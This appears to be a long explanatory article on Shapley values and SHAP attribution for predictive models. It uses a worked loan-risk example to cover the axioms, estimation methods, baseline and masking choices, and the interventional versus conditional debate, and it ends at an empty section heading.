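# What Shapley Values and Other Marginal Contribution Scores Reveal About Predictive Models

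## What is a marginal contribution score and how is it computed?

A marginal contribution score is the part of a predictive model's output that is attributed to one of its inputs. A predictive model might turn a borrower's history into a risk score, or a patient's test results into a risk of death. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways too complex to understand by reading the code. To explain a single output, analysts hide an input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They repeat this experiment and combine the results to compute marginal contribution scores. The best known of these scores is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players.

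Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 80, and the bank declines the loan. The applicant has high debt and a history of late payments. How much did each contribute to the score? Debt and late payments are *features*, or inputs to the model. The answer is an *attribution*, a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides the prediction among the features.

### A declined loan, worked by hand

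Let the model be simple enough to check on paper:

risk score = 10 + 20L + 10D + 40LD

L is 1 if the applicant has late payments and 0 otherwise, and D is defined the same way for high debt. The last term adds 40 points only when both are present. The applicant has both (L = D = 1) and scores 80, while someone with a clean record (L = D = 0) scores 10. The clean record is the *baseline*, the input to which the explanation compares the applicant, so the explanation has to account for the 70-point difference between the two scores.

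To measure what late payments contribute, the analyst runs the model as if they were unknown. The formula still needs a value for every feature, so the analyst *masks* late payments, which usually means replacing the feature's value with another, here the baseline's 0. The *value function*, v, defines what counts as the model's output when only some features are known. For this applicant, it has four entries.

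| Features revealed | Input to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | L = 0, D = 0 | 10 |
| late payments only | L = 1, D = 0 | 30 |
| high debt only | L = 0, D = 1 | 20 |
| both | L = 1, D = 1 | 80 |

A feature's *marginal contribution* is the change in output when the analyst reveals it after a given set of other features. Revealing late payments first moves the score from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20. Revealing them after the debt moves it from 20 to 80, a contribution of 60. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley value is the average of the two contributions, 40. High debt adds 10 if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 30. The two values sum to 70, the full change in the score from 10 to 80.

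The order matters only because of the term 40LD. Without it, late payments would get 20 and debt 10 in either order. With it, whichever feature is added second also gets the full 40. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 20 from this term. The Shapley value always splits an interaction equally in this way.

This attribution cannot distinguish the bank's model from one with no interaction. The model 10 + 40L + 30D, for example, gives this applicant the same score of 80 and the same attribution of 40 and 30, but it gives 50 to someone with late payments alone, where the bank's model gives 30. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) proposes a table of interaction values, which keeps the separate effects (20 and 10 here) on its diagonal and puts the shared 40 points in the cells for the pair. The table gives a fuller account, but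 it has a cell for every pair of features, which makes it long to read for a model with hundreds of features.

### Why not mask one feature at a time?

A quicker method starts from the full application and masks each feature once, on its own. Masking late payments drops the score from 80 to 20, a fall of 60, and masking debt drops it from 80 to 30, a fall of 50. Each fall measures how far the output would move if the model lost only that feature. The falls do not divide the prediction between the features, because both include the 40-point interaction and they sum to 110 when there are only 70 points to share. Starting from the baseline and revealing each feature on its own gives 20 and 10, which sum to only 30 because neither includes the interaction.

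Masking one feature at a time fails worse when features duplicate each other. A different model might return 80 for anyone with late payments, high debt or both, and 10 for everyone else. If an applicant has both, masking either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero, although together they account for all 70 points. The Shapley value gives each feature 35.

Another shortcut is to use only one order. The contributions then do sum to 70, but late payments get 20 or 60 depending on the order chosen, which has nothing to do with the applicant. Lundberg and colleagues found this fault in an unpublished heuristic for decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. The heuristic credits features in the order they appear in the tree. When an outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, all of them matter equally, yet the heuristic gives much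 less credit to features near the top of the tree than to those near the bottom.

### The general formula

With more than two features the principle stays the same, and there are simply more orders to average over. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, presented the calculation as a random process. Players join a group one by one, every order is equally likely, and a player's value is the expected amount by which his or her arrival raises what the group can win. Put features in place of players and the model's output in place of winnings, and the value of feature i is

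$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all d features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i to that group. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, derive it by counting orders. The members of S can be ordered in |S|! ways before i, and the remaining features in (d − |S| − 1)! ways after it, so |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of the d! possible orders qualify.

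For two features, both weights are 1/2, which gives the plain average used above. For three, the weights are 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 for each of the two groups with one other feature, and 1/3 when both others are known, so every group size gets the same total weight. As a check, suppose the bank's form also records the applicant's brand of phone, which the model does not use. Late payments now contribute 20 on their own, 20 after the phone, 60 after the debt and 60 after both. The weighted sum is 20/3 + 20/6 + 60/6 + 60/3 = 40, the same as before the phone was added.

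One of Shapley's own examples shows how the average treats duplicates. Traders hold single gloves, a matched pair is worth a dollar, and an odd glove is worth nothing. If one trader has a right glove and two have left gloves, the right glove's owner gets about 67 cents and each of the others gets about 17. Removing either left-glove owner alone doesn't change the group's total, so masking one player at a time would score both at zero. Their Shapley values are positive because each of them completes the pair in some orders.

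### Four properties, and the condition attached to them

Plenty of other averages are possible. The argument for this one is that it alone has four properties:

- *Efficiency*: the values sum to the whole amount there is to divide, 70 points in the loan case.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every group get the same value.
- *Null player*: a feature that never changes the output, like the brand of phone, gets zero.
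- *Additivity*: if a model is the sum of two models, a feature's value is the sum of its values in the two.

Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, state the theorem that any rule that divides the full total and satisfies the other three properties must be the Shapley value. Shapley listed three axioms in 1953. In Sobolev's version of them, in *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom also covers null players.

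The credit model illustrates the proof. Subtracting the baseline score of 10 leaves 20L + 10D + 40LD. Additivity allows an analyst to divide each term separately and add up the results. In 20L, debt is a null player, so late payments get all 20. In 10D, debt likewise gets all 10. In 40LD, the two features are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require that each get 20. The axioms therefore allow only one division, and the general proof, which Sarpong and Commey summarise, works the same way. Any value function on d features breaks down into 2^d − 1 terms, one for each non-empty group of features. Each term counts only when every feature in its group is present, and those features share it equally.

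Other scores are possible if we give up one of the Shapley value's properties. The Banzhaf value, for instance, gives every group S the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every order the same weight. The Banzhaf value generally lacks efficiency, so the features' scores may not sum to the total. If a model adds 90 points only when three features are all present, each feature makes a difference in one of the four groups that leave it out, so each gets 22.5, and the three values sum to 67.5 instead of 90.

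The four properties and the uniqueness theorem concern v, and a credit model does not come with a v. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shapley values with the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Somebody could observe the company's profit with half the employees absent, but a credit model has no risk score for an application with the debt field missing until an analyst decides what to put in the gap. The values 40 and 30 are the only ones with the four properties when a clean record fills the gaps, and another choice of replacement can lead to other values. Chen and colleagues warn readers not to confuse axioms that hold for the value function with axioms that hold for the model. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue that analysts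 have set up the calculation in so many ways, with such different results, that the uniqueness theorem becomes "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them. That seems right when the theorem is used to promote a particular piece of software, but once an analyst has fixed v and said so, the theorem settles how to divide the points.

### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley's 1953 paper was about what a player could expect to gain from a cooperative game, and for decades it was mainly economists who used the Shapley value. Statisticians later used it to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its variables. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an early application to single predictions, which divided the gap between a classifier's expected and actual output among the features and used sampling to avoid evaluating every group of features. The Quantitative Input Influence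 framework uses a closely related method.

The version most people now use comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number, or attribution, for each feature present. Three already used Shapley's equations. Of the others, LIME fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one input, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among all methods of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. First, the base value and the attributions must add up to the prediction, so a base value of 10 and attributions of 40 and 30 give a prediction of 80. Second, a feature missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so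 that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every group, its attribution must not fall.

They named the scores SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and published software to calculate them. Their theorem has the same condition as Shapley's, since it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", their term for the rule that turns a list of revealed features into an input the model can run on.

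### One applicant or the whole portfolio

The 40 and the 30 are scores for one applicant. Banks also want to know what matters across all their customers. For this, they usually calculate the scores for each customer and average their sizes, ignoring the signs so that increases and decreases do not cancel. People call the individual scores local and the averages global.

A feature's average score across all applicants can differ greatly from its score for one applicant. Suppose that of 100 applicants, 80 have clean records, 10 have only late payments, 5 have only high debt and 5 have both. With the clean record as baseline, late payments get 20 points for each applicant who has only late payments and 40 for each who has both, an average of 4 points across all 100. High debt averages 2. A manager who reads those averages could conclude that neither feature has much effect, but together they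 raise the prediction for the declined applicant from 10 to 80.

Lundberg and colleagues studied a model of death risk built on 79 measurements from 14,407 Americans. Some medical test results had low global importance but greatly raised the predicted risk for the few people whose results were far out of range. A bar chart of averages hides such cases, so the researchers plotted each person's score as a separate dot.

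Marginal contribution scores can also divide quantities other than the prediction. SAGE, a global method that Sarpong and Commey describe, divides the model's predictive performance among the features. Lundberg and colleagues divided the model's error among the features case by case in a test on hospital records. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The fault was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to one of the room labels changed visibly at the swap.

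### The cost of an exact answer

The credit example took four runs of the model. Each additional feature doubles the number of groups, so 10 features need 1,024 runs and 20 need about a million. The 79 measurements in the death-risk model would need around 6 × 10²³. When the baseline is a sample of 100 past customers instead of a single record, every group needs 100 runs. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth for every model. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reports that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models with some structure to exploit, such as linear models, decision trees and Gaussian processes.

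Shapley values are easy to compute for linear models. If masking draws replacements without regard to the features kept, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For models without structure that simplifies the calculation, we can estimate the Shapley value by averaging the feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of feature orders. The estimate is right on average, and its sampling error halves each time the number of orders quadruples.

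Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets more out of each run by turning the task into a regression. Every group of revealed features becomes a row of data, with a 1 for each revealed feature, a 0 for each masked one, and the value function's output as the quantity to predict. The method then fits a base value plus one coefficient per feature. If a row with s of the d features revealed has the weight

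$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

the coefficients that fit best are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the row with nothing revealed and for the row with everything revealed, so the fit has to match those two perfectly. For the loan, this forces a base value of 10 and coefficients that sum to 70. Call the coefficient for late payments a, which leaves 70 − a for debt. Two rows remain, with equal weights. The row with only late payments revealed has a true output of 30 and a fitted one of 10 + a, a miss of a − 20. The row with only debt revealed has a true output of 20 and a fitted one of 80 − a, a miss of 60 − a. The sum of the squared misses is smallest when a is halfway between 20 and 60, at 40.

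With many features, the method runs only a sample of the rows. Rows that reveal almost none or almost all of the features get the most weight. With ten features, a row that reveals one has 70 times the weight of a row that reveals five. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) describes two ways to improve the sampling. The first is to pair every sampled row with its complement, which reveals only the features the first row hides, so that each feature is revealed in the same number of samples. The second is never to draw the same row twice. With d features, a sampler that allows repeats can still be inaccurate after 2^d draws, although running each of the 2^d possible rows once would give the exact answer.

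Tree SHAP computes Shapley values without sampling. It works on decision trees and on the large collections of trees that analysts often use for tabular data such as loan records. The output at the end of any branch depends only on the questions along that branch, perhaps four of them, however many features the model has. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents an algorithm that uses this fact. It moves down the tree and records, at each fork, what proportion of all possible groups of revealed features would go each way. This is like running every group through the tree at once. Because Shapley values are additive, the algorithm can treat each tree separately and add up the results.

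The work then grows with the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the depth. The death-risk model has 6,765 trees, each at most four questions deep, so each has at most 16 end points. That comes to about 1.7 million steps per person, instead of 6 × 10²³ groups to evaluate. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that for another of their models, which predicts kidney failure from 333 features, reasonably precise sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for the ordinary scores and more than three years for the interaction values.

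Tree SHAP's values are exact in that they contain no sampling error. The method still has to fill in the masked features, and it has two rules for doing so.

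## What replaces a masked feature, and how much does the choice matter?

Most predictive models, like the bank's formula, cannot run with an input missing, so masking a feature means substituting another value for it. The first of Tree SHAP's two rules is a partial exception. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, when a split tests a masked feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training records that went each way. The second rule, like most other masking methods, takes values from other records and runs the model as usual.

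### One reference case or many

The simplest substitute is a fixed baseline b, a single case that supplies every replacement value:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; b_{N \setminus S})$$

Here f is the model and x is the applicant. Features in S keep the applicant's values, and the rest take their values from the baseline b. Analysts often set b to zero for every feature, to each feature's average, or to a chosen reference case such as the clean record.

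Replacing a masked feature with zero is harmless for a yes-or-no feature like late payments, but it makes no sense for an applicant's age. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical processes such as heat flow, recommends the mean for quantities like density, where zero is not a valid value. But the mean of a yes-or-no feature can be a value that no applicant has. If 15 of 100 applicants have late payments and 10 have high debt, the means are L = 0.15 and D = 0.10. Tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), so the choice among zero, mean and median can change an attribution fundamentally.

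The alternative is background data, a set of m rows that take turns as the baseline:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f\bigl(x_S,\; b^{(k)}_{N \setminus S}\bigr)$$

The value function is the model's average output when the masked features take their values from each background row in turn. Because Shapley values are additive, each final score is the average of the scores those rows would give as fixed baselines. This method, interventional SHAP, replaces the masked features without regard to the features kept. Conditional SHAP instead draws values likely to occur with the kept features. In practice, the software often uses only a sample of rows, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes, which adds some random variation to the scores.

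### The declined loan again

Suppose the baseline is someone with high debt but no late payments (L = 0, D = 1). The applicant also has high debt, so masking debt doesn't change the score. Revealing late payments moves the score from 20 to 80, whether debt is revealed first or second. Late payments therefore get 60 points and debt gets zero, compared with 40 and 30 under the clean-record baseline.

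With background data split equally between these two baselines, late payments get 50, the average of 40 and 60, and debt gets 15. The table adds two more comparisons using the 100 applicants described earlier, of whom 80 have clean records, 10 have only late payments, 5 have only high debt and 5 have both. In this example, the bank approves only the applicants with clean records.

| Baseline or background data | Average score there | Late payments | High debt | Total to explain |
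|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record (every approved applicant) | 10 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| High debt, no late payments | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Equal mix of the two above | 15 | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| All 100 applicants | 16 | 35 | 29 | 64 |
| The 20 declined applicants | 40 | 15 | 25 | 40 |

Every row uses the same model and applicant but a different comparison. The first row explains why this applicant scores higher than the people who got loans, and the second explains why the applicant scores higher than someone equally indebted who pays on time. The last row reverses the ranking of the two features because late payments are common among declined applicants (15 of the 20 have them), so they distinguish this applicant from that group less than debt does.

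The model can still use a feature that gets a zero in this table. In the second row, debt gets zero, but its presence raises the points for late payments from 20 to 60.

Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. Their example is also a declined loan, and they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything he or she cannot change, such as age. All the points then go to features the applicant might be able to change, such as education.

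### Black squares, blurs and missing words

In a table of loan records, a replacement value can come from another applicant, but images have no obvious equivalent. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, explain that a convolutional network slides filters across an unbroken grid of pixels, so an analyst cannot leave a hole in the picture. The usual substitutes are black, grey, random colours, noise or a blurred copy. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examined the assumptions about missing information behind several of these choices. One fault of black is that it leaves any part of the photo that is already black unchanged, so that part scores zero, as debt did above, even if it is the beetle that the model has identified.

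Black patches can also add information. Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in photographs and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The predictions drifted towards crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons, which look roughly like a photograph covered in black squares. The network changed its answers quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, the network's predictions were largely unrelated to the subject. A marginal contribution calculated from such runs combines the effect of losing part of the photo with the effect of adding a black square.

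The researchers then generated LIME explanations with eight different replacement colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under any two colours agreed little more than random rankings would. The experiment used LIME, but Kernel SHAP runs the model on the same kind of masked image, so its rankings can also depend on the replacement colour.

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, called tokens, and can run with some of them missing. When Jain and colleagues dropped tokens instead of painting them black, the predictions mostly stayed the same. The explanations were also perfectly consistent, but only because there was no fill colour to vary. Removing the regions ranked highest by the transformer's own explanations changed its predictions faster than removing random ones, which is better evidence for the explanations. For ResNet-50, removing top-ranked regions and removing random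 ones changed the predictions about equally fast.

Retraining a convolutional network on partly blacked-out images also reduces the problem, but the analyst is then explaining a different network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a network that correctly finds a brain tumour in a scan, then switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. Its method takes less computation than retraining. It leaves the network unchanged and fits a linear correction to the outputs, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. For a model with two classes, the correction has only six adjustable numbers. It reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by as much as methods that need more computation. But the scores then describe the corrected model,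 and the correction is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) require a replacement image to remove information without producing images far from the training data. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. For most of them, the network still predicted a class with high confidence when the entire image consisted of replacement pixels. The researchers designed a new baseline by adjusting an image until it activated no features in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off between the two requirements, but each network needs its own baseline.

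Deleting part of a text input can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that read records such as loan applications as text. In its example, deleting the 5 from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", and the model may react to the nonsensical age. The method therefore removes the whole field, including its label.

Another option is to replace the word with a neutral placeholder. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this introduces nothing unfamiliar. Whether that is true depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a mask token as its baseline because its model learned to fill in such tokens during training, so the token stands for "no information." Most language models instead learn to predict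 the next word and have no such token, so a placeholder or a string of zeros is another unfamiliar input for them.

Models that take both an image and a question can also run on the question alone, which gives a rare chance to check directly how closely hiding the image matches leaving it out. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of hiding the whole image from one such model with a true text-only run on 100 samples. On a measure where 0 means identical answer probabilities, blocking the model's attention to the image scored 0.37, while black, grey and blurred images scored between 2.7 and 3.3.

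The choice mattered less for the study's own purpose, which was to estimate how far the model relied on the text. The study combines the Shapley values for each sample into one number, and all six methods ranked the samples in nearly the same order (correlations of about 0.95 or higher), although the average shifted from −0.33 to −0.61. The comparison did not measure whether the methods agreed about which parts of an image mattered, which would be stronger agreement than agreeing about which answers relied on text.

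### Testing whether masking represents absence

Usually there is no true run without the feature to compare with. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, proposed a test that does not need one. It treats each term from the proof of Shapley's theorem as a pattern that counts only when all its features are present. The strength of any pattern S is

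$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

which for late payments and debt together, with the clean record as baseline, gives 80 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 40. Good masking should switch off every pattern that contains the masked feature and create no new ones.

Ren and colleagues measured this by dividing images into an 8-by-8 grid, masking some cells at random and adding up the strength of all the patterns in the masked image. They then subtracted the strength found in pure noise and divided by the strength in the original image to get a ratio, where lower is better.

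| Replacement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the visible cells | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Replacing cells with zeros in the digit images left more pattern strength than the originals had. The mean was the best conventional replacement for digits and the worst for photographs. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were only 20 images from each collection, but they don't support treating any one replacement as a safe default.

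The learned baseline in the last row is the researchers' own proposal. They look for the replacement values that leave the fewest strong patterns across a set of inputs, reasoning that the simplest account of the model is probably the right one. An exact search takes too much computation for images, so they use an approximation that penalises patterns among few features. The baseline is trained to weaken patterns, so a low ratio is partly expected.

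For the 100 loan applicants, with the clean record as baseline, the 80 clean applicants trigger no patterns, the 15 with one problem trigger one each and the 5 with both trigger three each, for a total of 30. The other three possible baselines all give at least 100, so the rule selects the clean record. If the proportions were reversed, so that 80 applicants had both problems and 5 had clean records, the rule would select L = D = 1, and the declined applicant would get zero for both features. The rule tends to select whatever is typical of the sample, so its result depends on which sample someone chooses.

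Ren and colleagues also checked the Shapley values themselves, using invented functions for which they could work out the right answer. Their baseline got every feature right, compared with 83% for zero, 73% for the mean and 34% for Kernel SHAP. The right answer is debatable, though. One function contains the term −1.98a(b − 0.94), with a and b both equal to 1. The researchers treat b as absent when it equals 0.94, so the correct score for a is −0.06, and they count the zero baseline's score of +0.87 as an error. But raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1.86 to the output when b is 0 and subtracts 0.12 when b is 1, so +0.87 is the correct average for a comparison with zero. It is wrong only if 0.94 is already accepted as the reference. In a test on digits, where a decision tree's structure supplied the answers, the gap was narrower, with 97% for their baseline and about 93% for the others.

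Later papers in this line kept the patterns, and *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes a method that adds a second kind, which counts when any of its features is present. This matters for a rule that favors simple descriptions. The earlier model that returns 80 for late payments, high debt or both, and 10 otherwise, takes three of the original patterns to describe (70, 70 and −70), but only one of the new kind. The learned baseline seems to have been used less. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) says the replacement is usually the feature's mean, the option that did worst on photographs in 2021. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) masks words in language models with a "specific baseline embedding", a fixed set of numbers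 in place of the word's own.

### Is dependence on the baseline a fault?

The same model and applicant have now produced scores of 40 and 30, 60 and 0, and 15 and 25, depending on the reference. Critics can fairly ask what the scores are worth if an analyst can reorder them this way. Sarpong and Commey reply that baseline dependence is a failure only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one true attribution. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour". In their example, a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it because only that feature differs from the baseline.

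This reply is convincing for the loan. Each row of the table gives the right division for a comparison someone might want to make, and a reader who knows the comparison can interpret the numbers.

The argument that stating the baseline is enough is less convincing for images. Masking with black squares compares a photograph with a partly blacked-out copy, but people almost always want to know what the network would do without that part of the scene. Stating that the squares were black doesn't tell them. Sarpong and Commey partly concede this when they call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or average image, because if some baselines are wrong, stating which one was used cannot be enough. Their recommendation is also doubtful, since blurring did worse than black in tests by Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, and both blurring and the mean did worse than zero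 on Ren and colleagues' photographs.

The reply also leaves open who should choose the baseline, and on what grounds. *OperatorSHAP* advises choosing case by case and reporting the choice with the scores, and Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist also includes this disclosure. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing is a burden and that sometimes no baseline is compelling, in which case they suggest averaging over many. Averaging still requires choosing a population, and the table shows that all applicants and declined applicants give opposite rankings. The most defensible basis for the choice is the comparison that the person receiving the explanation cares about. For a declined applicant, that is probably a comparison with people who were approved.

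But the bank may prefer a different baseline. Suppose its model penalises older applicants, and the bank follows the suggestion to match the baseline to each applicant's age. Age then gets a score of zero for everyone, no matter how large the penalty is.

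## Do the scores show which features the model relies on?

To judge whether a score of zero for age is misleading when the bank's model penalises older applicants, we need a definition of "using a feature" that doesn't rest on the scores. *Model reliance* is the degree to which a trained model's output depends on a feature, whatever that feature does in the world. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure it by swapping one feature's values between records at random. The feature then carries no information about the outcome, and the model's predictions get worse to the extent that they depended on it:

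$$\text{model reliance} = \frac{\text{average loss with the feature's values swapped}}{\text{average loss on the original records}}$$

Loss is any penalty for wrong predictions, such as squared error. A reliance of 1 means swapping does not change the loss, and a reliance of 2 means swapping doubles it.

Suppose the bank's formula, 10 + 20L + 10D + 40LD, typically misses the true risk of the 100 applicants from before by 10 points, in either direction and regardless of the features. Its average squared error is then 100. Giving each applicant a late-payment record drawn at random from the 100 adds 262 to that error, for a reliance of 3.62. Doing the same with debt instead adds 150, for a reliance of 2.50.

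Some analysts instead retrain the model without the feature and measure how much accuracy it loses. Fisher and colleagues object that this compares two models and so doesn't measure how much either of them relies on the feature. If late payments and high debt always occurred together, a model retrained without late payments could be just as accurate, even if the original model used only late payments.

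Reliance describes accuracy over many records, while SHAP divides a single output among the features without using the real outcome, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They should still agree when a model ignores a feature completely. The model's reliance on that feature is then 1, and the feature's attribution should be zero, but one of the two main versions of SHAP can give it a nonzero attribution.

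### A feature the model ignores

The two versions differ only in the value function. Let X be a record drawn at random from the population and x the applicant:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional formula is on the left. The conditional formula, on the right, averages only over records that match the applicant on the revealed features. Matching makes no difference if the features are independent, but the two formulas generally give different results when features are correlated.

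Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example small enough to settle by hand. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data the two are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. For a record where both are 1, the value functions are:

| Features revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
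| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row, where the analyst reveals x₂ alone. Interventional SHAP still draws x₁ at random, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional SHAP averages over only the records where x₂ is 1, and x₁ is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1. As a result, interventional SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ a score of 0. Under conditional SHAP, whichever feature is revealed first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0, so each feature scores 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

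Half the credit goes to x₂, an input the model doesn't use. Shapley's theorem still holds, because the conditional value function changes when the analyst reveals x₂. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that an input that never changes the prediction always scores zero under interventional SHAP, but under conditional SHAP this holds only for independent features.

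The fault also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten measurements from diabetes patients, and the fitting procedure kept only three of them. Conditional SHAP still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also found that if each of a patient's measurements is unique in the data, as precise measurements often are, all ten features get the same score, whatever the model does with them. Revealing any one measurement leaves only that patient's own record, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit, and averaging over every order gives each feature an equal share. Analysts avoid this by counting near matches as matches, but they have to choose how near a match must be, and that choice changes the scores.

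Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which swaps a feature's values only among records that agree on everything else. In the two-input example it equals 1 for both features, meaning no reliance on either, although the model outputs only x₁. They designed the measure to isolate the information that a feature alone provides, and here x₁ provides none that x₂ doesn't. That is a fact about the data, and I think the same explanation applies to conditional SHAP.

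### Setting the inputs at will

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined SHAP with the conditional formula. Their software approximated it with the interventional formula, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula is the correct definition, and they wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional formula more accurately.

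Their argument separates an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers in the model's input fields. In life, debt may cause late payments, or a lost job may cause both. Inside the computer, an operator can type any value into the late-payments field and the debt field stays as it was. Only the typed values determine the output. To find the effect of setting some fields to the applicant's values, the analyst should therefore fix those fields and let the others vary as they usually do in the population, without adjusting them to match. In the notation that Judea Pearl introduced for interventions, where do(·) means setting a variable by hand instead of observing it,

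$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr] = v_{\text{int}}(S)$$

Here, Y is the model's output rather than whether the borrower repays, so the analyst needs no theory of what causes default. Interventional SHAP divides up causal effects, but only effects on the model's output.

This view has largely prevailed in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional formula by default. Convenience probably helped, since conditional SHAP requires estimating the distribution of the masked features for every possible group of revealed ones.

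Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but these add less than their argument does because the setup presupposes the answer to the question in dispute. They took linear models and defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which for a linear model is the interventional Shapley value. They then found that interventional SHAP came closer to this than conditional SHAP did, on both simulated data and smartphone sensor readings.

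The main objection is that interventional SHAP runs the model on inputs that cannot occur. For example, it filled in the third row of the table by running the model on x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. With real data, it may combine one applicant's age of 20 with another's 30 years of employment. Training does not ensure that the model gives sensible outputs for such inputs, but those outputs still go into the average.

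A small change to the example shows how misleading this can make the scores. Suppose the model is x₁ + 100x₁(1 − x₂). The second term vanishes whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the model still outputs x₁ on every real record. For the record where both are 1, interventional SHAP now gives x₁ a score of 25.5 and x₂ a score of −25. These scores correctly describe the formula, which returns 101 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, but they don't show how the model treats actual applicants. Conditional SHAP still gives both features 0.25 because it depends only on the model's outputs for real records.

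This also makes conditional SHAP less useful to an auditor. Models that output x₁, x₂ or the average of the two make the same predictions on these data, so conditional SHAP gives them all the same scores. Interventional SHAP gives them different scores.

### True to the model or true to the data

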